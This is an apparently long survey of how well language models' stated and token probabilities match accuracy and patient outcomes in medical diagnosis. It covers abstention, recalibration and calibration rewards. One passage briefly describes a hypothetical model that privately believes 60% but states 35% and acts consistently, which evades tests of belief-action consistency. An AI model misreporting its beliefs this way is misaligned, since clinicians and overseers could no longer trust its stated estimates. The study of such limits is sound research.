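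Describing outcomes as gains or losses has a larger effect on some models. "90 of 100 patients survive" and "10 of 100 patients die" give the same odds, but may lead to different choices between a safe option and a gamble. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could open cards with further details before choosing. Two models still chose the safe option at rates that differed by 28 to 66 percentage points between the two wordings. These models answered without reasoning, and the paper cites Ge and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models are largely insensitive to such wording.

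### Beliefs of a model and beliefs of one run

A reasoning model might treat a long flight as decisive in one run and barely mention it in the next. To measure how much this variation affects the stated probability, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning, none of which stated a number, about each of 30 cases per subject. They then sampled five probabilities after each piece.

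About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning it had written. For the breathless patient, answers might cluster around 20% after one piece of reasoning and around 45% after another. A model's probability answers usually predicted its decisions better, and its decisions predicted its probability answers better, when both followed the same reasoning. But answers from a different run still helped, so runs of one model share a good part of their beliefs. It therefore makes sense to talk about both what the model tends to believe about a patient and what it believes in a particular run.

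A belief can also change within a run. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents choosing among four actions switched their preferred action six times on average before settling on one, typically about halfway through their reasoning.

Variation between runs can make an honest model fail the first condition of Yamin and colleagues, who asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. Suppose a model's estimates average 50% for one patient and 20% for another. It might state 35% for both in one run, then recommend a scan only for the first patient in another. The recommendation would then carry information that the stated 35% lacks. In their experiment, repeated answers about one case had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so noise may explain some of the failures. Averaging many stated probabilities for each patient would reduce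 the failures caused by noise, but not those caused by information the model consistently omits.

### Bets and penalties

Earlier models often acted against their stated confidence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured a model's confidence in an event, then gave it the market's probability and asked it to place a bet that would maximize a stated utility. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its confidence favoured, and the GPT models mostly bet on the other side.

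Most of the models had bet correctly on a fair coin, so they understood the task. The market's probability is new information, but it doesn't justify the mismatch, because a model that believes 70% and sees a market at 40% might reasonably move to 55%, and "yes" would still be the better bet. The models also chose similar sides under two different utility functions, so their bets were consistent with each other but not with their measured confidence.

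In one other test, models could search for an answer when unsure, and in another, a user told them they were wrong. Models searched more and gave way more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate. Better-calibrated models were barely more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.17, though seven models are too few for a precise estimate. Pal and colleagues think this could be because the measured confidence isn't the belief the model acts on, or because the model has no fixed belief.

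Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong one. The best policy is to answer only when confidence is at least

$$\tau=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. On a very hard set of exam questions, the ten models almost never abstained, even with a penalty of 100. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer changed little.

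Every model scored better when the researchers applied the formula to its stated confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' stated confidence was often useful but the models didn't use it. Yet for penalties of 10 or more, every corrected score was still below zero, which is what a model that never answered would have scored. The gain may therefore come mostly from answering less. Even so, the models clearly failed to abstain, whereas Smolin and Wilder's strongest models followed thresholds well. One possible reason for this difference is that post-training makes models reluctant to leave a question unanswered, while a recommendation not to screen a patient is still an answer.

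Stated confidence may be more closely tied to what a model will do than to whether it is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, and only later told them that they could either give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, confidence stated in words predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. The difference was 0.02 for token probabilities. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern for stated confidence.

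A simple threshold could produce such a difference. If a model withholds every answer below 60% confidence, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, however inaccurate that confidence is. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. If this holds for diagnoses, a model's statement that it is "90% sure of pneumonia" may be a better predictor of whether it will stand by that diagnosis than of whether the patient has pneumonia.

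### When to commit to a diagnosis

A doctor learns findings one at a time and has to decide when they are enough. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, simulated this with 1,050 cases from published reports. After each finding, a model could wait or submit one of ten diagnoses as its final answer. Three other AI models had marked the point at which the findings ruled out all diagnoses but one. At each step, the researchers also read the model's probabilities for the ten diagnoses in a copy of the conversation.

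All nine models tested often submitted a diagnosis at the wrong time. Qwen3-8B submitted too early in 99% of cases. Larger and newer models did so less often, but they often kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient. Among cases still open at that point, the models gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%, so in many of these cases they favored the correct diagnosis without submitting it. Extended reasoning made early submission almost universal in the seven models tested with it. For Qwen3-32B, the share of cases submitted too early rose from 35% to over 99%, while accuracy fell from 59% to 14%.

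Submitting early doesn't by itself contradict a model's beliefs, because doctors also act before ruling out every alternative. A better test is to rearrange the early findings, which changed 29% to 53% of outcomes. Much of this is expected, because a model that submits early will have seen different findings under each order. But outcomes also often differed when a model reached the marked point under both orders with nearly identical probabilities. Those probabilities don't by themselves explain the different outcomes, which could come from a small difference near the model's threshold, chance, or the order itself.

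Across models, confidence and the amount of evidence together predicted, with an AUROC of 0.835, whether a model would submit next. Adding the model's tendency to submit and how much its probabilities had just changed raised the AUROC to 0.854, so by this measure the additional influence of these two factors is real but modest.

### What choices cannot reveal

The tests by Yamin and colleagues and by Smolin and Wilder cover one yes-or-no fact at a time. A model could pass them separately for embolism, pneumonia and heart failure and still act as if the three probabilities added up to 120%.

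We also can't fully separate a model's beliefs from its preferences by looking at its choices. Suppose a model states a 35% probability of embolism for both pregnant and other patients, but avoids scans in pregnancy because of the radiation. If embolism is rarer among these pregnant patients, the model's choices will carry information about the outcome, so it will fail the first condition even though it reported its actual estimate. This happens because the estimate is wrong for pregnant patients and the model's preferences depend on the patient. Yamin and colleagues count any such pattern as belief because their data can't distinguish beliefs from preferences.

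A model that passes might still not believe what it states. Yamin and colleagues note that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. Suppose a model privately puts an embolism at 60%, states 35%, and chooses every action as if 35% were true. It would behave just like a model that really believed 35%. Even a simple hospital calculator that turns a patient's chart into a risk score and applies whatever threshold the doctor enters would do very well on Smolin and Wilder's kidney prompts. An interpretationist might accept the calculator's behaviour as a minimal kind of belief, while Smolin and Wilder leave open whether predictable behaviour is enough.

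Kumaran found that Gemma 4's activations just after an answer predicted whether the model would later withhold that answer. Shifting the activations along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld answers. This suggests that the stated number and the decision draw on a shared internal state, but not that the model uses the stated number to make the decision.

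## How well confidence matches accuracy and patient outcomes in medicine

A doctor can use a model's probabilities without knowing whether they guide the model's decisions, as long as they match how often the predicted outcomes occur in patients. Most studies instead compare a model's confidence with exam answer keys, because exam questions are plentiful and easy to mark. Some use diagnostic cases, and a few use real patients' outcomes. Models tested on more than one of these tend to do best on exams, so a good exam result is weak evidence that a doctor can trust a model's probabilities for real patients.

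### Exam questions

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in May and June 2024 on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. Each model had to give a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, without reasoning first. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to the token for its chosen letter.

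All nine models typically stated a confidence of 90 or more, whether they were right or wrong. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, the least accurate model, and 0.70 for GPT-4o, the most accurate. Token probability had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.87 for the same two models. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time when it gave its chosen answer letter a probability of almost exactly 100%, and 66% of the time when the probability was lower.

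GPT-4o's good Brier scores, 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for stated confidence, mostly reflect its accuracy. It answered 89% of the questions correctly. A model with the same accuracy that stated 89% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.10, which is roughly what GPT-4o's stated confidence scored.

Token probability may not have the same advantage in reasoning models. In this test the answer letter came first, so its probability reflected the choice between the options rather than a conclusion already reached in a chain of thought.

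The way researchers ask for confidence also matters. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar (2025) had 12 models from 2024 or earlier divide 100% among the four options of each question. The test used 655 licensing exam questions, each in three wordings. GPT-4o was 63% confident on average and 74% accurate, so it was underconfident here, although it had been overconfident on different questions in Bentegeac and colleagues' test.

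Average confidence across the 12 models was still nearly the same for right answers (76.1%) as for wrong ones (74.4%). The abstract reports a gap of 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, but the detailed results vary more. Four models had higher average confidence in their wrong answers, and the largest gap in the expected direction was 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average confidence (70%) was close to its accuracy (74%), but its confidence was only three points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

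Newer models do better. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and five models from 2025 on 2,000 Indian medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they sent the question and the answer back to the model and asked for a rating from 0 to 100. These are averages over the specialties:

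| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), although GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were more accurate. Its lead over GPT-5 is far too small to be meaningful, but its lead over Gemini 2.5, which was overconfident, is better supported. The best figures may be about as low as this design allows, because with 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE above zero. If its answers fell into four groups of 25 and it was right about 90% of the time in each, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.05.

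Calibration also varied by subject. The average ECE across the six models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that answers in preventive medicine are more open to dispute, but they did not control for how hard the questions were.

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, looked at specialties in more detail, testing ten open models, most of them from 2024, on 1,810 questions. The models wrote long answers that ended by choosing an option. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten sampled answers per question, was the best measure of uncertainty overall. For DeepSeek-R1-70B on common specialties, it had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.66 and 0.17 for the average token probability. Token probability probably did worse here than in Bentegeac and colleagues' test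 because the average covers every word of a long answer, most of which have little to do with which option is right.

A measure that takes less compute did almost as well. Testoni and Calixto measured the length of the model's reasoning and counted the questions and uses of "Wait" in it. A simple regression on these three features, trained on 40% of the questions the model answered, reached an AUROC of 0.79 on the rest.

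The most accurate model in a specialty often did not have the most useful confidence. In obstetrics and gynaecology, Llama-3.2-3B answered only 51% of questions correctly but had the best discrimination of the models shown. In paediatrics, Llama-3.1-70B was less accurate than DeepSeek-R1-70B (85% against 89%) but better calibrated. OpenBioLLM-70B, a biomedical model, was the most accurate on questions about procedures but had the worst calibration and discrimination on them. A hospital therefore can't rely on a model's average score when choosing one for a single department.

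By late 2026, exam questions had become too easy to test the best models. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) used 172 rheumatology questions from the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training. In October 2026, GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of them correctly in both Spanish and English, with an average stated probability of 98.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.015. Writing "99%" after every answer would have produced an ECE of 0.004. There was only one wrong answer, and the answer key may be out of date on that question, so nobody can tell from these results whether the model lowers its confidence when it is wrong.

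### Diagnostic cases

Madrid-García and colleagues also gave the models 70 case descriptions, mostly published reports of rare rheumatic diseases and conditions that resemble them, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in 52 of the 70 cases. GPT-6 Sol and Gemma 4 12B wrote their probabilities as text. Jev and GPT-6 Luna returned a probability for each option without generating text.

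| Model | Accuracy, exam in English | ECE, exam in English | Accuracy, 52 cases | ECE, 52 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.4% | 0.014 | 76.9% | 0.074 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.7% | 0.062 | 63.5% | 0.113 |
| Jev | 91.9% | 0.010 | 50.0% | 0.174 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82.6% | 0.063 | 40.4% | 0.313 |

Jev had the lowest calibration error on the exam but was overconfident on the cases, where its average probability was 66% and its accuracy 50%. GPT-6 Luna went from underconfident on the exam to overconfident on the cases. A hospital that had checked either model on exam questions would have been misled about how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy on diagnoses, even within the same specialty.

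GPT-6 Sol's result is the most encouraging. Its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.87 on the cases. All 23 answers to which it gave at least 90% were right, compared with 17 of the other 29. The 2024 finding that stated confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones therefore doesn't hold for this model, though it still holds for small models that run on a laptop, such as Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, whose AUROCs on the cases were between 0.57 and 0.62. In a sample this small, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of 0.074. Published case reports may also have been in the training data, which would make the cases easier than new patients.

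Diagnosis is easier with a list of candidates, which a doctor seeing a new patient doesn't have. For open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment, Testoni and Calixto cite Savage and colleagues, who found that agreement between sampled answers was a better measure of confidence than token probability or stated confidence, in both discrimination and calibration, though it was still not well calibrated. The models they tested are now old, but the semantic entropy results on newer models are consistent with these findings.

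Agreement between samples is a poor guide to accuracy when every sample contains the same mistake. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a bleed in the brain, but the question also states that the patient has no brain. Of the models tested, all released by early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate at 52%, while five physicians averaged 66%. Kim and colleagues also ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and even the best models' answers agreed with each other far more often than they were correct.

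A model that is calibrated on ordinary questions will look overconfident on questions written to mislead it, so these results don't contradict the better ones. They matter because real patients can be misleading too. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive in *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that his team had seen something similar, with models giving the same numerical confidence for unfamiliar patients as for textbook cases.

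*Aletheia* (2026) describes diagnostic software for clinics with few resources. The software had an ECE of 0.275 and was worst calibrated for the most dangerous conditions. It lists the possible diagnoses in order of probability, with a label for severity, and doesn't present the probabilities themselves as its main signal.

### Guessing rates

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" that measures how willing a model is to guess, not how well calibrated it is. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

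The hallucination rate here is the share of questions a model fails to get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a probability of 90%, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a probability of 30%, and 15 are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines. A second model declines 80 questions and answers 20 with 100% confidence, getting 10 wrong. Its hallucination rate is only 11% (10 of 90), but its ECE is 0.50. Whether a model should guess at 30% confidence depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which calibration doesn't measure.

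In 18 of the 70 rheumatology cases, the correct diagnosis was missing from the list. Madrid-García and colleagues added "None of the above" to every list, but GPT-6 Sol never chose it in those 18 cases and picked a wrong diagnosis every time. GPT-6 Luna chose it in four of them. When the correct diagnosis was listed, Sol's probabilities matched its accuracy fairly well.

Without that extra option, a model has to divide 100% among diagnoses that are all wrong. Six of the nine model set-ups gave at least one of these wrong answers a probability of 90% or more. The doctor who gives the breathless patient 50%, 20% and 30% would also have divided 100% among wrong diagnoses if the patient turned out to have asthma.

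### Revising a diagnosis as facts arrive

Script concordance tests, which medical schools have used for decades, test how a doctor changes a judgement when given a new fact, whereas exam questions supply all the facts at once. For example, a doctor suspects an embolism and then learns that one of the patient's calves is swollen. The doctor must say whether, and by how much, this makes an embolism more or less likely. Examiners score the answer against those of an expert panel, usually giving partial credit for answers that only some of the panel chose.

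*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy et al., 2025) collected 750 such questions from ten sets of tests. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%. The reasoning model, o1-preview, scored lower than GPT-4o, although it usually does better on medical exams. The study compared these scores with those of 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The models matched or outperformed students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the gap between language models and senior residents to overconfidence.

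These tests come close to measuring likelihood ratios because the questions are about the change in a probability, not its level. But the answers are graded against expert opinion rather than patients' outcomes, so a model that revises its probabilities exactly as Bayes' theorem requires would lose points wherever the panel gives a symptom too much weight. All four models date from 2024, and the tests of belief updating described earlier found that newer reasoning models follow Bayes' theorem closely when a prompt supplies the numbers. Those tests don't show whether newer models are also better at judging how much a symptom such as a swollen calf should change a probability.

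Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases that unfold in steps, from a first list of possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis) to treatment. The newest models were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. All the models did worst on the differential diagnosis, often failing more than 80% of those questions. They did best on the final diagnosis.

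The 80% failure rate makes the problem look worse than it is, because a model failed a question unless it selected every correct option and no incorrect one. With ten options, a model that judged each one correctly 85% of the time would fail about 80% of such questions if its errors were independent. On the study's ordinary measure, accuracy on final and differential diagnosis still differed by about 21 percentage points, which is large. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, so the newest models could probably have done better.

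Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors preserve their uncertainty. Their data don't quite show this, because the study did not measure any probabilities. A model might give embolism an 8% probability and leave it off its list of diagnoses as too unlikely. It would then fail the question even though it had preserved its uncertainty.

### Estimates of a patient's risk

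Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians who had answered the same questions in a survey. They ran each of five cases 100 times in October 2023 and compared the estimates with reference values from research. The table gives median estimates for four of the cases:

| Case | Before test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After positive test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
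|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |

These medians can be used to calculate how much GPT-4 changed the odds after each test. In the heart case, its estimate before the test was right, but it then multiplied the odds by about 70, when the reference values imply a factor of two or three. In the breast cancer case, its estimate before the test was too high, and it then multiplied the odds by about nine, when the reference values imply a factor of 15 or more. These two errors cancelled out, so its estimate after a positive result was right.

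In the last case, the question mentioned a urinary tract infection, but the patient only had harmless bacteria in the urine. Some clinicians noticed this discrepancy, which GPT-4 apparently missed. GPT-4's estimates before the test still had a smaller average error than the clinicians', because the clinicians' answers varied more widely. The fifth case supplied the numbers and required only a calculation. GPT-4's median answer was the correct 2%, while the clinicians' was 95%.

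The clinicians' errors also give reason to be cautious about script concordance tests, which use doctors' judgements as the standard. In the pneumonia case, even attending physicians gave a median probability of 85% before any test, at least twice the reference value.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that o1-preview's estimates on the same five cases were similar to GPT-4's, except that they were closer to the reference in the heart case. Weisenthal (2024), in *ChatGPT and post-test probability*, tested an older model, the free ChatGPT of mid-2023. It stated Bayes' theorem correctly for events called A, B and C, but when the events were Covid, a positive test and a cough, it ignored the effect of the cough on the test's sensitivity in half of 20 attempts. Current reasoning models handle the formula well, so these older results can mostly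 be set aside. But a correct formula would not have fixed the 72% estimate for pneumonia, which was wrong before any test.

Real patients' outcomes are a harder test. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, adapted a small open model with nine billion parameters to medicine and tested it on both exam questions and hospital records. Like Jev, it returns probabilities without writing text. On three sets of exam questions and case vignettes its ECE was between 0.03 and 0.06. On patients it was much higher:

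| Outcome | Patients affected | AUROC | ECE | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.93 | 0.286 | 0.007 |
| Stay of more than seven days | 22.9% | 0.69 | 0.191 | 0.027 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.272 | 0.024 |
| Admission from emergency triage | 37.9% | 0.75 | 0.147 | 0.041 |

The model put the average risk of death at 31%, about twelve times the true rate. It still ranked patients by risk very well, with an AUROC slightly above the 0.90 of a conventional statistical model trained on up to 1,000 labelled admissions. Part of this success may come from adapting the model with notes from the same hospital database as the test patients.

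The same error looks like underconfidence when it is measured as confidence in an answer. An estimated 31% risk of death means 69% confidence that the patient will survive, but about 97% of patients do. If a hospital used these estimates to send everyone above a 20% risk to intensive care, it would run out of beds.

*DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system that screens for diabetes, had the same problem even though its developers had trained the underlying model on patient records. The model's token probabilities averaged 21%, but only 6% of patients developed diabetes within a year. After correcting the probabilities, the developers reported a Brier score of 0.054 as a sign of good calibration. That is only slightly better than the 0.056 from giving every patient a 6% risk. When an outcome is rare, almost any forecast that stays near zero gets a low Brier score.

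Larger models may do better, since GPT-6 Sol's probabilities on the rheumatology cases were far better than those of small models. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* reports that GPT models ranked patients with a brain haemorrhage about as well as an established risk score. But MedJev's mortality estimates show that a model can rank patients well and still give poor probabilities.

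### Calibration and inner distributions

Lee and colleagues corrected the mortality estimates with a two-parameter formula fitted to patients with known outcomes. The correction lowered the ECE from 0.286 to 0.007 without changing the patients' ranking by estimated risk or anything inside the network. Because the ECE changed while the model stayed the same, neither value can show whether the model holds an estimate of risk.

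A model can hold an explicit, coherent distribution and still be badly calibrated. The ideal predictor of case reports described earlier followed Bayes' theorem exactly, but its probability of an embolism was twice the correct figure for the hospital's patients. Similarly, the nearly constant token scores that Gao and colleagues found show only that this way of asking was uninformative for those models.

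It is just as easy to produce calibrated probabilities without any distribution. Writing "99%" after each of GPT-6 Sol's exam answers would be almost perfectly calibrated, as would giving every patient in the diabetes study a 6% risk, even though these numbers would represent nothing about the individual question or patient.

Good discrimination is better evidence, because a model can't reach an AUROC of 0.93 for deaths by giving every patient the same probability. Its output must depend on information about each patient. But the conventional statistical model reached 0.90 with simple rules about hospital codes and laboratory values, and few people would say that it weighs possible diagnoses. Good discrimination therefore shows that a model uses relevant information, but not that it has turned this information into a probability for each disease.

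These studies also test only a small part of such a distribution. The rheumatology models assigned probabilities to as many as 18 diagnoses in each case, but the researchers scored only the probability of the diagnosis the model selected, so the results don't show whether the other probabilities were calibrated.

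## Obtaining better-calibrated estimates from the model itself

MedJev's estimates of the risk of death were about twelve times too high on average, and a formula with two parameters nearly eliminated the error. Poor calibration is often easier to repair than poor discrimination, but the available repairs depend on what one has access to. A doctor with an ordinary chat window can only change the prompt. Some software can also read token probabilities, a hospital with confirmed outcomes can correct the estimates afterwards, and a developer can train the model to give better estimates.

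### Asking for a number or reading the answer token

The simplest method is to ask the model for an estimate. A doctor who needs a patient's risk should ask for that risk, not for the model's confidence in its answer. Repeating the question in new conversations and averaging the estimates reduces random variation, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the estimates share.

A program that can read token probabilities can instead offer fixed options, as Gao and colleagues did with "Yes" and "No", and use the probability of the answer's token. Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, compared this method with stated probabilities for six open models on five medical datasets. Four datasets contained exam questions, and one of those datasets was in Chinese. The fifth contained questions about social circumstances, such as employment and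 tobacco use, recorded in the notes of 200 real patients. The researchers reduced every question to two options.

Token probabilities had a higher AUROC than stated probabilities almost everywhere, though Llama 3.1 70B on US licensing questions was an exception. The gap was generally larger for small models. One reason for the gap is that models usually state probabilities in multiples of 10%, so many cases get the same value. Models also sometimes chose an answer and then gave it a probability below 50%, which can't happen when one reads the probability of the more likely of two tokens.

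Gu and colleagues call token probabilities more reliable than the probabilities a model states in its text, but they compared the two on discrimination, not calibration. Most models put both kinds of probability close to 0% or 100% even when they were wrong. A doctor could therefore use the token probability to rank patients, but should not assume that a token probability of 98% means a 98% chance of being right.

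Token probabilities also become less useful when a model reasons before answering, and many commercial models don't provide them. For the strongest reasoning models, the confidence the model states is often the only estimate available, and GPT-6 Sol's results on rheumatology cases suggest that it can now be fairly good.

### Correcting the numbers with labelled cases

Post-hoc recalibration leaves the model alone and replaces each of its probabilities with a better one. It needs a set of cases with known outcomes. Temperature scaling, the simplest version, divides the log-odds by a constant $T$:

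$$\operatorname{logit}(p')=\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}$$

One chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on the labelled cases. Suppose a model is right only 70% of the time when it states 93%. A temperature of about 3 turns 93% into 70%, 99% into 82%, and 80% into 61%. The order of the cases stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change.

Temperature scaling can't move a probability across 50%, which makes it a poor remedy for a model that overstates every risk. Lowering an estimate of 31% to 2.6% requires a $T$ of about 0.22, which would also raise an estimate of 60% to 86%. A second parameter that shifts all the log-odds up or down solves this problem.

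Isotonic regression makes only one assumption about the shape of the error, which is that a higher score should never mean a lower risk. Suppose a model assigns risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% to four groups of 100 patients, and the observed rates are 4%, 12%, 8% and 25%. The second and third groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both the average of 10%. The corrected risks are 4%, 10%, 10% and 25%. Merging creates ties, so the AUROC can change slightly, although the order of two patients is never reversed. Because the method is so flexible, it may fit chance differences between groups when there are few labelled cases.

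A correction also applies only to patients like those used to fit it. Suppose that 20% of the breathless patients at one hospital have an embolism and that, after correction, a patient with a positive test gets the right probability of 53%. At a second hospital, only 5% have one, and the test works equally well. The odds of an embolism after a positive test should be about a fifth as high there, which gives a probability of 19%, but the old correction still gives 53%. If only the base rate differs, the second hospital can calculate the adjustment. If its doctors also write notes differently or see patients with other conditions, it needs its own labelled cases to fit a new correction.

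Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found a similar failure when the type of question changed instead of the hospital. They trained a separate language model to predict whether another model's answers were right. Its expected calibration error was 0.07 on the kind of questions it had trained on, but averaged 0.24 on six other sets. This classifier is more complex than a temperature, so a temperature's calibration error may not rise by the same amount.

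Labelled cases are also useless for correcting overconfidence if the model gets nearly all of them right, as GPT-6 Sol did on the rheumatology exam. To get around this, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, damaged a copy of a model by making it unlearn easy questions or by randomly switching off parts of its attention layers. They trained a probe to predict the damaged copy's mistakes, then applied the probe to the original model. On hard science questions, this probe was notably better calibrated than one trained on the undamaged model, and it lost little calibration on easy questions. Hospitals have less need of this method because models misdiagnose plenty of real patients, though someone has to confirm the correct diagnoses before those cases can be used.

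### A reward for calibrated confidence

Ordinary training on checkable problems gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani and colleagues had the model write a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the reward. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

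$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Suppose the answer is correct with probability $p$. With probability $p$ the reward is $1-(1-q)^2$, and otherwise it is $-q^2$. The expected reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr)-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q=p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. For the breathless patient with a 50% probability of pneumonia and a 20% probability of embolism, "pneumonia, 50%" has an expected reward of 0.25 and "embolism, 20%" has 0.04. Overstating the probability of pneumonia as 90% lowers the expected reward to 0.09.

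Without the correctness term, the reward would be $-(q-c)^2$, and the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd diagnosis with 0% confidence, while an honest "pneumonia, 50%" would lose 0.25. Cross-entropy is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no upper limit, so it can cause the same problem even with the correctness term. With natural logarithms, the honest answer would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while the absurd diagnosis with 0% confidence would get 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scoring rules avoid this problem if the correctness term has enough weight.

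The researchers tested the method, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), on Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered questions about short passages, and the researchers had removed the necessary evidence from some of them. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. The table compares this model with one trained on correctness alone, whose confidence the researchers measured in several ways. The last two columns are averages over six sets of questions unlike the training questions.

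| Source of confidence | ECE, trained task | AUROC, trained task | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

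RLCR lowered accuracy on the trained task only slightly (62.1% against 63.0%). The answer-token probabilities had the best AUROC on that task but were far too high. Temperature scaling, which the comparison did not include, might have made them a strong alternative.

RLCR had the best figures on other tasks, but its calibration error of 0.21 is still large. In mathematics, RLCR and the classifier both had an error of 0.10, and the classifier was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

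Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on the trained task rose only to 0.09. When they asked the other model to write one, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Adding "think carefully about your uncertainty" to a doctor's prompt therefore probably won't help much.

Training also made the model's confidence more coherent, even though the reward never compares one answer with another. When repeated runs gave different answers to the same question, the model's confidences in them added up to about 100% on the trained task. On unfamiliar tasks they added up to more than 100%, but the excess was smaller than without RLCR. This partly supports the reply to Goldstein that rewarding accurate probabilities can produce coherence as a by-product.

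### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

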